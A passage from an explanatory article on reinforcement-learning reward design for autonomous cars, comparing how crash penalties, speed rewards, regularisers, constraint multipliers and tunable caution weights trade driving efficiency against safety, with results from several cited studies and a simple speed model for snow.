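| Avoid collision, text, plus speed | 16 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 716 m | 2.0 km |

The policy rewarded only for survival drove at about 20 m/s in training, while the policy also rewarded for speed drove at about 31 m/s. The slower policy never crashed in the training traffic, but in the densest traffic it crashed one more time than the faster policy and covered much less distance.

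The success rate is measured per unit of time, so it favours slow cars. The image version did slightly better on this measure than the policy rewarded for survival and speed, but the two crashed about equally often per kilometre.

The last row allows a comparison at similar speeds. When Ye and colleagues added a speed reward to the text version, it covered almost the same distance in training traffic as the policy rewarded for survival and speed (926 m against 930 m). In the densest traffic, it had one more successful drive out of 17, a difference that could easily be chance. Even the video version's lead of 14 successes to 10 is uncertain, because a lead at least that large would occur about one time in eight if the two policies were equally safe.

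Another comparison gives better evidence about the choice of reward. Ye and colleagues also trained policies to make the scene resemble safe driving, rather than to make it unlike a collision. With text descriptions, both policies completed all 17 drives in the training traffic and covered nearly the same distance, 673 m with the "safe driving" reward and 682 m with the "collision" reward. In the densest traffic, the "safe driving" policy completed 4 drives and the "collision" policy completed 10.

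The two policies had the same success rate and almost the same average speed in training, so neither a low starting score nor slowness explains the difference. The video and image versions also did better in the densest traffic with the "collision" reward, though the image version was already ahead in training. The experiment repeated only the test drives, so the results may partly reflect differences between individual trained networks. It changed what the reward measured, not how much weight the reward gave to safety.

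### Smooth driving on a real model car

Racing is a demanding test of whether a policy trained in a simulator works on a real vehicle. In *Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality*, Chisari, Liniger and colleagues (2020) trained policies to drive a 1:43 scale car around an 18 m track with walls. The policies differed mainly in their regulariser, an extra training penalty meant to prevent jerky control.

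Every version had the same basic reward. The car earned points for progress along the track and lost 0.01 whenever it came too close to the edge or its tyre forces came too close to their limit. The tyre-force penalty is a form of caution aimed at distribution shift. The simulator did not model how tyres behave when the car brakes and corners hard at the same time, so the penalty discouraged the car from entering situations where the simulator was unreliable. Chisari and colleagues did not test the policies without this penalty, so its effect is unknown.

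They compared training without a regulariser to training with each of three regularisers. The first subtracted a penalty for rapid changes in steering and throttle from the reward. The second penalised large weights in the network. The third penalised rapid control changes when updating the policy, but left the reward unchanged. The simulator column for safety gives the time per lap the car spent within 2 cm of a wall, and the real-car column gives the time it spent outside the track limits.

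| Regulariser | Lap, simulator | Time near wall, simulator | Lap, real car | Time outside limits, real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 s | 0.04 s | 13.5 s | 2.2 s |
| Penalty in the reward | 11.3 s | 0.16 s | left out | left out |
| Penalty on network weights | 9.8 s | 0.09 s | 13.2 s | 1.8 s |
| Penalty in the policy update | 9.8 s | 0.02 s | 11.4 s | 1.1 s |

Penalising abrupt control in the reward produced the slowest laps in the simulator and the most time near the wall. Chisari and colleagues left this method out of the real-car results because it performed so badly. They explain that the agent struggles to learn whether a low reward came from a bad position on the track or from abrupt control. In one of their three simpler test tasks, the agent failed to learn with three of the four penalty sizes. A penalty meant to make a policy gentler can therefore make it slower and less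 safe if it interferes with learning.

Two policies had the same lap time in the simulator, but on the real car the one with the penalty in the policy update was faster and spent less time outside the limits. Its advantage therefore didn't come from driving slowly. Smoother control probably made the real car behave more like the simulated one, because the simulator left out some effects of sudden manoeuvres, such as the shift of weight between wheels.

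All the policies had trained with random errors added to the simulated motion. Without these errors in training, the real car could not complete a lap. Chisari and colleagues set the range of the added errors to cover about 80% of the errors they had measured on the real car, because covering all of them made the policies too conservative.

Three more hours of training on the real car reduced the best policy's average lap time from 11.4 to 11.0 seconds and its time outside the limits from 1.1 to 0.4 seconds. Training in the new conditions made the policy both faster and safer, whereas a higher caution weight usually makes a policy safer but slower.

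A policy can still learn when its reward includes a smoothness penalty. In *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots*, Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy to fly many drone designs. Their reward penalised changes between successive motor commands and gave a fixed penalty for a crash. The policy then flew three very different real six-rotor drones without further training.

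However, the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. In simulation, Konstantaropoulos and colleagues compared this policy, which receives a description of the drone's design, with policies trained for a single design and with a general policy that receives no description. All the policies had the same reward, so the comparison tests the value of information about the drone.

### Caution without a change of reward

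Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, also kept the reward fixed while varying the training conditions, the action space and the simulator's model of the motor and steering. A larger model car earned points for progress around a 17 m track and lost 1 point for leaving it. The researchers tested the policies on the real car.

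One experiment kept the reward fixed and randomised the friction between tyres and track by different amounts during training. More variation generally led to slower laps and less driving beyond the track's edge. The policies had no memory of previous steps, so they couldn't work out the current friction and had to drive cautiously enough for the whole range.

When Czechmanowski and colleagues randomised other properties as well as friction, such as the car's mass and weight distribution, the policies were slower and strayed further off the track than those trained with varied friction alone. The researchers chose a small amount of friction variation for their main policy as a compromise between speed and robustness.

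The action space mattered even more. The main policy chose how quickly the wheels' target speed should change, up to a limit. Another policy set the target speed directly, so the target could jump suddenly. Both earned about the same reward in the simulator, but on the real car the second often went more than 20 cm beyond the track's edge and could not complete 10 laps without crashing. If a designer changes the reward and the action space together, the action space may account for all of the improvement in safety.

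Another comparison shows why a speed cap is useful. The table gives results over 20 laps on the real car. The off-track measure is the distance beyond the track edge multiplied by the time spent there, averaged per lap. The model-based controller repeatedly plans ahead using the same model of the car that the policies trained on.

| Driver | Average lap | Off-track measure |
|---|---|---|
| Main policy | 5.77 s | 0.0022 m·s |
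| Policy trained without a model of motor and steering delays | 6.79 s | 0.0012 m·s |
| Model-based controller | 5.80 s | 0.0008 m·s |

The policy trained without the delays was 18% slower than the main policy and scored 45% lower on the off-track measure. The only difference in its training was a less accurate simulator, so its apparent caution does not come from a different reward. Testing the main policy with a speed cap would show whether slowness alone explains the lower score. The model-based controller strayed even less while driving almost as fast as the main policy, so a car does not have to be slow to stay on this track.

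## Choosing how much efficiency to give up for caution

A cautious reward usually makes a car slower, so the designer has to decide how much speed to give up. The simple speed model used earlier to compare crash and time penalties can help quantify this trade-off. In the model, the total penalty per metre of road is the sum of a time term, c/v, and a crash term, kCv². At the best speed, the time term is always twice the crash term. If the crash term at the best dry-road speed is 1 unit, the time term is 2 units and the total is 3.

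### One speed for dry roads and snow

Suppose snow makes crashes four times as likely at any given speed. This assumption is plausible, since the car in the first section needed 3.5 times as much braking distance on snow. The best speed varies with the cube root of 1/k, so the best speed on snow is 63% of the best speed on dry roads. The table shows the cost per metre for a car whose best dry-road speed is 50 km/h.

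| Speed | Dry road: time + crashes | Snow: time + crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, best for dry roads | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 31 km/h, best for snow | 3.17 + 0.40 = 3.57 | 3.17 + 1.59 = 4.76 |
| 38 km/h, a compromise | 2.61 + 0.59 = 3.20 | 2.61 + 2.35 = 4.96 |

A car that always drives at 31 km/h instead of 50 loses 0.57 units on every dry metre and saves 1.24 on every snowy one. If a share p of its driving is on snow, the slower speed is better when

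1.24p > 0.57(1 − p), which gives p > 0.32

So if the car has to choose one of these two speeds, the slower one is better only when snow makes up more than about a third of its driving. This threshold depends on how dangerous snow is, but not on how the designer values time and crashes, as long as the same values determine both speeds. If snow made crashes eight times as likely, the threshold would fall to 24%.

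A designer who has no idea how much snow the car will meet can do better than either extreme by choosing 38 km/h, which scores about 0.2 units worse than the best possible speed on each surface. That is a fairly small loss, but the designer needs to know roughly how dangerous snow is to choose this speed.

A policy that recognises snow and adjusts its speed has a cost of 3 on dry roads and 4.76 on snow. If a tenth of the driving is on snow, its average cost is 3.18, compared with 3.30 for a policy that always drives at 50 km/h. The best single speed for this mixture is 46 km/h, which has an average cost of 3.27. Slowing down everywhere therefore achieves only about a fifth of the cost reduction that recognising snow would.

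Recognising snow helps even if the car sometimes gets it wrong. With 10% snow, a car that switches between 50 and 31 km/h still does better than one that keeps to the best single speed if it mistakes up to 19% of dry driving for snow, provided it never misses snow. If it never gives a false alarm, it can miss up to 79% of the snow. False alarms matter more here because the car drives nine times as far on dry roads as on snow.

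### Adding progress and speed to a safety reward

*V-Max* compared three rewards and kept the rest of training the same. The cars drove through short scenes from recorded traffic, in which the other vehicles repeated their original movements.

- The safety reward deducts 1 point for a collision, for leaving the road or for running a red light.
- The navigation reward has the same deductions, adds 0.2 points for each step in which the car advances along its route, and deducts 0.6 for each step off the route.
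- The behaviour reward adds further terms to the navigation reward: 0.5 points per step for comfortable driving, up to 0.3 for driving close to the speed limit, and a deduction of 0.6 for exceeding it.

(The printed formula for the speed term uses the larger of 1 and the ratio of speed to the limit, which would pay the same at every legal speed. The smaller of the two is probably what the designers meant.)

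The table gives averages over three training runs. Distance is a percentage of the distance the human driver covered in the recording, and it can exceed 100% because the route continues past the point the human reached.

| Reward | Drives without a failure | Drives with a collision | Distance | Comfortable drives | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 96.7% | 2.2% | 79% | 57% | 0.67 |
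| Navigation | 97.3% | 1.8% | 165% | 50% | 0.86 |
| Behaviour | 96.2% | 2.5% | 200% | 35% | 0.83 |

Adding a reward for progress more than doubled the distance the car drove without making it less safe. Adding an incentive for speed increased the distance further, but it also led to more collisions and fewer comfortable drives, even though this was the only reward function that rewarded comfort. The navigation reward had the best overall score.

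The safety reward led to a slightly higher collision rate per drive than the navigation reward, although the difference is small compared with the variation between training runs. If the distance column is a fair guide to how far the cars drove, the gap is much wider per kilometre, with the safety reward leading to about 2.6 times as many collisions as the navigation reward and more than twice as many as the behaviour reward.

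Part of this may be an artefact of the simulator. The other vehicles do not react, so when a car drives more slowly than the human did, the vehicle behind can run into it. *V-Max* describes this as a common problem with replayed traffic. About a third of the collisions of its best agent were not the agent's fault, but it doesn't report this figure separately for the three rewards. Real drivers would usually brake, but a car much slower than the surrounding traffic relies on them to do so, and a reward that ignores their reactions will not count that risk correctly.

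The comparison also used familiar data. *V-Max* did test policies on nuPlan, a dataset from other cities and scenes, but every policy in that test had the navigation reward, so it doesn't show whether the safety reward would have generalised better or worse. A policy trained on the Waymo dataset completed 97.3% of Waymo drives without a failure, but only 87.7% of nuPlan drives. Its collision rate hardly changed, at 1.8% and 1.9%. Since the only other failures counted were leaving the road and running a red light, red lights must account for most of the drop. Driving more slowly would not have solved that problem. A policy trained on both datasets did well on both, which supports varied training.

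### Signs of over-caution

A policy is over-cautious when the progress it loses or the hazards it creates outweigh the harm it prevents. For example, in *Optimal Reward Shaping*, Özkaya and Gauger (2026) trained a simulated car to park between two other cars. When the collision penalty dominated the reward, the car either stood idle on the open road or drifted away from the parking space, which they call a "cautious coward" policy. Under other badly balanced rewards, the car entered the parking lane and then twitched backwards and forwards without parking.

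They trace the cowardly behaviour to early training, when the car still crashes too often to learn that parking is worthwhile. In that case, the problem may lie in the training rather than the reward. If a successful manoeuvre yields more total reward than standing still, the car may need easier practice rather than a lower collision penalty. For example, some episodes could start with the car at the edge of the parking space or inside it, as half of the training episodes did for Özkaya and Gauger's car.

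Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) provide a striking example of over-caution that did not come from the reward in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*. They trained cars to overtake a slow vehicle on a simulated two-lane highway. Two of their methods had the same reward, the same limit on harm and similar networks, and differed in how the car explored during training. Each resulting policy then attempted 2,000 drives:

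| Exploration method | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORAC | 1,013 | 97 | 3 | 887 |
| COX-Q | 1,897 | 99 | 4 | 0 |

The ORAC policy ran out of time in 44% of its drives and still collided about as often as the other policy. It had nearly twice as many collisions per successful drive, so a delivery service would gain nothing from this caution.

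ORAC encourages the car to try actions that might bring a high reward and a low cost. When those two aims conflict, one can overwhelm the other. COX-Q, which Li and colleagues propose, adjusts the direction of exploration in dangerous situations so that neither the estimated reward nor the estimated cost gets worse. This may explain the difference, but they trained each driving policy only once, so chance may have contributed. ORAC also ran out of time much less often in the other two scenarios, in 12 and 86 of 2,000 drives.

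When penalties differ in size, a car can learn to accept a smaller one to avoid a larger one. Li and colleagues tried penalising collisions more than other failures, and found that the car would leave the road instead of learning to avoid other vehicles, especially where avoiding a collision required a series of well-timed actions. Their final design therefore gave every kind of failure a penalty of 10. This removed the incentive to leave the road, but it also means the car isn't trained to choose an empty verge over a collision when it can't avoid both, which could matter a great deal in real traffic.

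### When a manoeuvre needs commitment

Too much weight on safety can also make a car worse at avoiding a crash. Lee and Kong (2025) tested this in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*. Oversteer is a skid in which the rear tyres lose grip and the car turns further than the driver intended. In their simulation, a car on a slippery road (μ = 0.4) is pushed sideways at the rear and has to regain control while avoiding up to two obstacles 30 to 70 m ahead, which it can't do by braking alone.

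The reward had separate weights for keeping clear of obstacles, for moving forward, and for stable and comfortable driving. A successful episode earned a further 50 points, and a crash or spin lost 50. The researchers changed one weight at a time, retrained the policy and tested it in 100 episodes, compared with 500 for the original policy. The table orders the results by the ratio of the safety weight to the progress weight, with the weight for stability and comfort held at 0.2.

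| Safety weight | Progress weight | Ratio | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 82% |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 6 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 59% |

Halving the safety weight made little difference, but raising it by half reduced successes from 82% to 65%. Lee and Kong suggest that the heavier penalty made the policy too conservative while the car was sliding. Lowering the progress weight had a similar effect, which fits this explanation because only the balance between the terms should matter. Changing the stability weight had the largest effect, with successes falling to 38% when it was halved. Raising it by half reduced them to 66%, perhaps because the policy made fewer sharp corrections.

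The effect of the safety weight has another possible explanation. The safety term becomes a bonus at every step in which the car is more than 5 m from any obstacle or road edge, and a successful episode ends once the car has been stable for five seconds. A larger weight therefore also increases the reward for postponing the end, as a reward for every second without an accident would. Lee and Kong don't say how the failed episodes ended, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart. They also appear to have trained only one policy for each setting. The drop to 65% is too large to be due to chance in the test drives, but it could partly reflect an unlucky training run.

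Lee and Kong also tested the original policy with 20% less friction, and its success rate fell to 37%. But they never changed the friction and the weights together, so it remains unknown whether a policy with a higher safety weight would have coped better on the more slippery road. They attribute the lower success rate to a lack of grip that even full counter-steering could not overcome. If so, the useful caution would have been to drive more slowly before the skid, but the policy took control only after the push, when the car was already travelling at about 70 km/h.

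### Searching for the weights

A weight sweep, like the one for oversteer, trains a policy for each of several settings and compares the results. It is simple and makes few assumptions, but each setting requires a new training run, or several if the designer wants to rule out chance results. The number of combinations also grows quickly as weights are added, and five values for each of three weights already give 125.

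Özkaya and Gauger automated the search for settings for their parking car. They adjusted 14 numbers together, 11 from the reward and three from the learning method, because the best reward weights depended on how the agent learned. They first tested a widely spread set of settings. A statistical model then predicted which untried setting was most promising, and they updated the model with each new result. They limited the search to 500 training runs of 10 million steps each. Each trained policy parked 1,000 times from random starting positions.

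The initial settings scored 26.7 out of 100 on average, while the best setting found scored 95.6. Comparing an average with a maximum overstates the benefit of the search method, and the best initial setting would have been a fairer baseline. The difference still shows how sensitive the policy was to the reward weights. The tests also used the same parking space and surroundings as training, so a designer can't assume that the best weights would suit another street.

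A search also needs a score, which implicitly sets a weight on caution. In the parking task, a car scores zero if it collides or if it ends more than 300 pixels from the space, so the search did not favour a car that stayed far away over one that crashed. This did little harm because the car could learn to park almost perfectly, but it would matter on a road where some crashes are unavoidable.

In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) of Toyota use a score that combines ordinary driving with emergencies:

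score = route completion in ordinary scenes × (1 − collision rate in hazardous scenes)

The score is the fraction of routes a policy completes multiplied by the fraction of hazardous scenes in which it avoids a collision. A parked car therefore scores zero, as does a car that crashes in every hazardous scene. A policy that completes 90% of its routes but collides in 40% of the hazardous scenes scores 0.54, while a more cautious one that completes 70% and collides in 20% scores slightly higher, at 0.56.

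The weight the score gives to a crash, relative to an unfinished trip, depends on how common such hazards are. When both parts of the score are close to 1, one percentage point of collisions in the hazardous scenes counts about as much as one point of route completion in the ordinary ones. A crash therefore in effect counts as much as 1,000 unfinished trips if a hazard of this kind occurs on one trip in 1,000, but only as much as ten if it occurs on one trip in ten. The designer has to decide whether that weight is right before using the score to select a policy.

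Any search is also limited by the conditions it tests. In the speed model, a sweep on dry roads will find 50 km/h, however thorough it is. To find a speed that also suits snow, the designer has to include slippery roads in the tuning tests, and reserve other conditions for the final test.

### Setting a limit on harm

A designer may find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than to put a price on a crash. Constrained training takes such a limit, d, and finds the caution weight automatically. The usual method gives the policy the objective

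return − λ × (expected harm − d)

where λ, the multiplier, acts as the caution weight. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Improve the policy with the current value of λ.
2. Estimate the harm that the policy causes. Raise λ if it is above d and lower λ if it is below, but never below zero.

If the harm settles at the limit, λ settles at the weight that produces that level of harm. Li and colleagues used this approach for their driving tasks, and so did several of the methods that Kwon and colleagues tested on diabetes patients.

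A limit on the crash rate can lead to a different speed from a fixed crash penalty. Suppose the limit is the crash rate per metre at 50 km/h on dry roads, and the car has to meet it on snow as well. Snow quadruples the crash rate, which grows with the square of speed, so the car has to drive at 25 km/h. With the original crash penalty, the best speed on snow was 31 km/h. At that speed, the car has 59% more crashes per metre than on dry roads, because avoiding the extra crashes would take too much time. The limit has the same effect on snow as doubling the penalty, and it raises the cost per metre there from 4.76 to 5 units by the designer's original valuation.

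This applies only if snow has its own limit. If one limit covers the average over all roads, a single multiplier produces the same pattern as a fixed penalty, and snow remains more dangerous than dry asphalt. An average can therefore look acceptable even when most of the harm occurs in a small part of the driving.

The estimate of harm in step 2 can also be wrong. The agent is trained to choose actions with high estimated return and low estimated harm, so it tends to select actions whose harm it has underestimated. Crashes are rare, so there is little data to correct the error. If the estimated harm is below the limit while the true harm is above it, training lowers λ when it should raise it. In tasks where simulated robots had to reach goals without touching hazards, Li and colleagues found that agents underestimated harm early in training and exceeded the limit in both training and tests.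 They consider this underestimation a bigger obstacle in such tasks than the way the agent explores.

To reduce the error, they trained five networks to predict the whole range of possible costs. In the robot tasks, they trained the policy and adjusted λ using the average of the worse half of the predictions, plus a margin for disagreement between the networks. This is a form of conditional value at risk. By the end of training, the bias in the cost estimates was close to zero and the robots stayed within the limit.

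If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps rising. The driving tasks are an example. Each failure had a cost of 10 and the limit was 0.01 per drive, or one failure in 1,000 drives. Even with COX-Q, the cars failed in 5.2% of the overtaking drives, 0.7% of those through an intersection and 1.1% of those through a T-junction, which is about 7 to 50 times the rate the limit allowed. Li and colleagues set the limit this low to keep reducing the cost as far as possible. But the final value of λ then depends on how long training lasts and how quickly λ can change, rather than on a decision about how much harm is acceptable.

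Lastly, the limit shapes the policy only during training, and only for the conditions it trains in. A car that meets the limit exactly at 50 km/h on dry roads, but does not recognise snow, will exceed it fourfold on snow, much as Kwon and colleagues' policies exceeded theirs with new patients. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), by Yan, Cui and colleagues, gives the same warning about penalties and multipliers, especially early in training and under distribution shift. Their system adds an explicit safe distance, large enough for the car to stop if the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can. Calculating that distance requires known braking limits, so on snow the system needs the right friction coefficient.

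### Penalties for waiting and for risk

A time penalty is the simplest remedy for a car that stays still, but it can also give it an incentive to crash. In the roundabout reward, waiting ten seconds behind an obstacle lost as many points as hitting it. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) warn of the same problem in *Balancing Progress and Safety*.

Discounting puts a ceiling on the cost of waiting. If each step costs c and the discount factor is γ, waiting forever costs

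c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

If the car receives a penalty of c at every time step, the discounted total for waiting forever is c/(1 − γ), or 100c when γ is 0.99. At ten steps a second, that equals ten seconds of undiscounted penalties. A crash penalty larger than this total is enough to make waiting score better than ramming the obstacle, as long as no other reward terms interfere. When γ is 0.999, the total rises to 1,000c, so a designer who raises the discount factor to make the car plan further ahead may also have to raise the crash penalty.

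Abouelazm and colleagues remove the penalty for running out of time, so that the car can wait at a junction as long as necessary. To keep it from waiting forever, they reward the distance it covers. They warn that if this reward has the lowest weight, the car may learn never to move. They therefore give progress the same high priority as avoiding risk. Speed and position in the lane have a lower weight, and comfort has the lowest. Each term ranges over one unit, which makes it easier to see how much the weights matter.

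The risk term is a penalty that depends on the lengthwise and sideways distance to another vehicle or obstacle. It is 1 when the two are about to touch and falls towards zero beyond a desired clearance. One version uses fixed clearances. Another calculates them from the speeds and accelerations of both vehicles, assuming the other vehicle behaves in the worst way it might. Because the car loses points for driving too close even without a collision, it can learn caution from many near misses instead of a few crashes.

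In simulated intersections without traffic lights, this reward reduced collision rates by an average of 21% compared with other rewards, and the cars made more progress. This is encouraging because merely slowing the cars down should have reduced progress. But the clearances depend on the designer's assumptions about braking, and a car that learns them on dry roads will follow too closely on snow unless it also learns to recognise the lower grip.

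The reward also penalises leaving the road more than hitting another vehicle at any speed below the maximum. Leaving the road loses 1 point and a collision loses 0.5 + 0.5v/v_max, before both are multiplied by the same weight. A car that can avoid a slow collision only by driving onto the verge therefore has a reason to collide instead. Li and colleagues found the reverse problem, in which cars left the road to avoid a larger collision penalty.

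Li and colleagues tried similar risk penalties, based on the distance or time to a collision, and found that the car learned faster at first but ended up worse than with a simple cost for actual failures. They suspect that such penalties focus learning on a few kinds of danger and make the car less likely to find other solutions. They report the result only briefly and give no figures, so it carries less weight than a full comparison. Both this finding and the more favourable one may be correct, since the tasks, learning methods and exact penalties were different. A designer could use a risk penalty to speed up early learning and then check whether the finished policy does better without it.

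### A setting that can change after training

Sweeps, limits and risk penalties all fix the balance between efficiency and caution before the car goes into use. A designer can instead train one policy for many balances. At the start of each training episode, the designer draws a caution weight at random, uses it in the reward, and gives it to the policy as an input. After training, an operator can choose the weight without retraining the policy.

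This could be especially useful for snow. In the speed model, the danger of the road and the crash penalty matter only through their product, kC, so quadrupling the penalty lowers the best speed by 37%, just as snow does. A weather service could tell the operator that snow is falling, and the operator could raise the weight from 1 to 4. The car would then drive at 31 km/h without recognising snow itself, and would incur 3 units on dry roads and 4.76 on snow. A single policy also lets the designer compare a range of settings, though it may perform worse at each setting than a policy trained for that setting alone.

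Some agents with a planner already have such a setting, for example the caution factor in Gibson and colleagues' off-road vehicle. A trained policy has to learn what the setting means, and it may fail to, as happened with the language model that did not follow the accuracy target in its prompt. A designer should therefore test on several kinds of road whether speed falls as the caution weight rises.

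The range of weights used in training also matters. If the policy was trained with weights from 0.5 to 2, a weight of 4 is an unfamiliar input, and the car's response to it is uncertain. A wider range avoids this but includes weights at which staying parked is the best policy, at least until the car has learned to drive well. Starting with low weights and widening the range later might help, in the same way as gradually raising a crash penalty.

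Like any crash penalty, the setting has no effect if no crashes happen on the training roads. The designer would have to include some slippery roads in training, or attach the setting to a direct penalty on speed.
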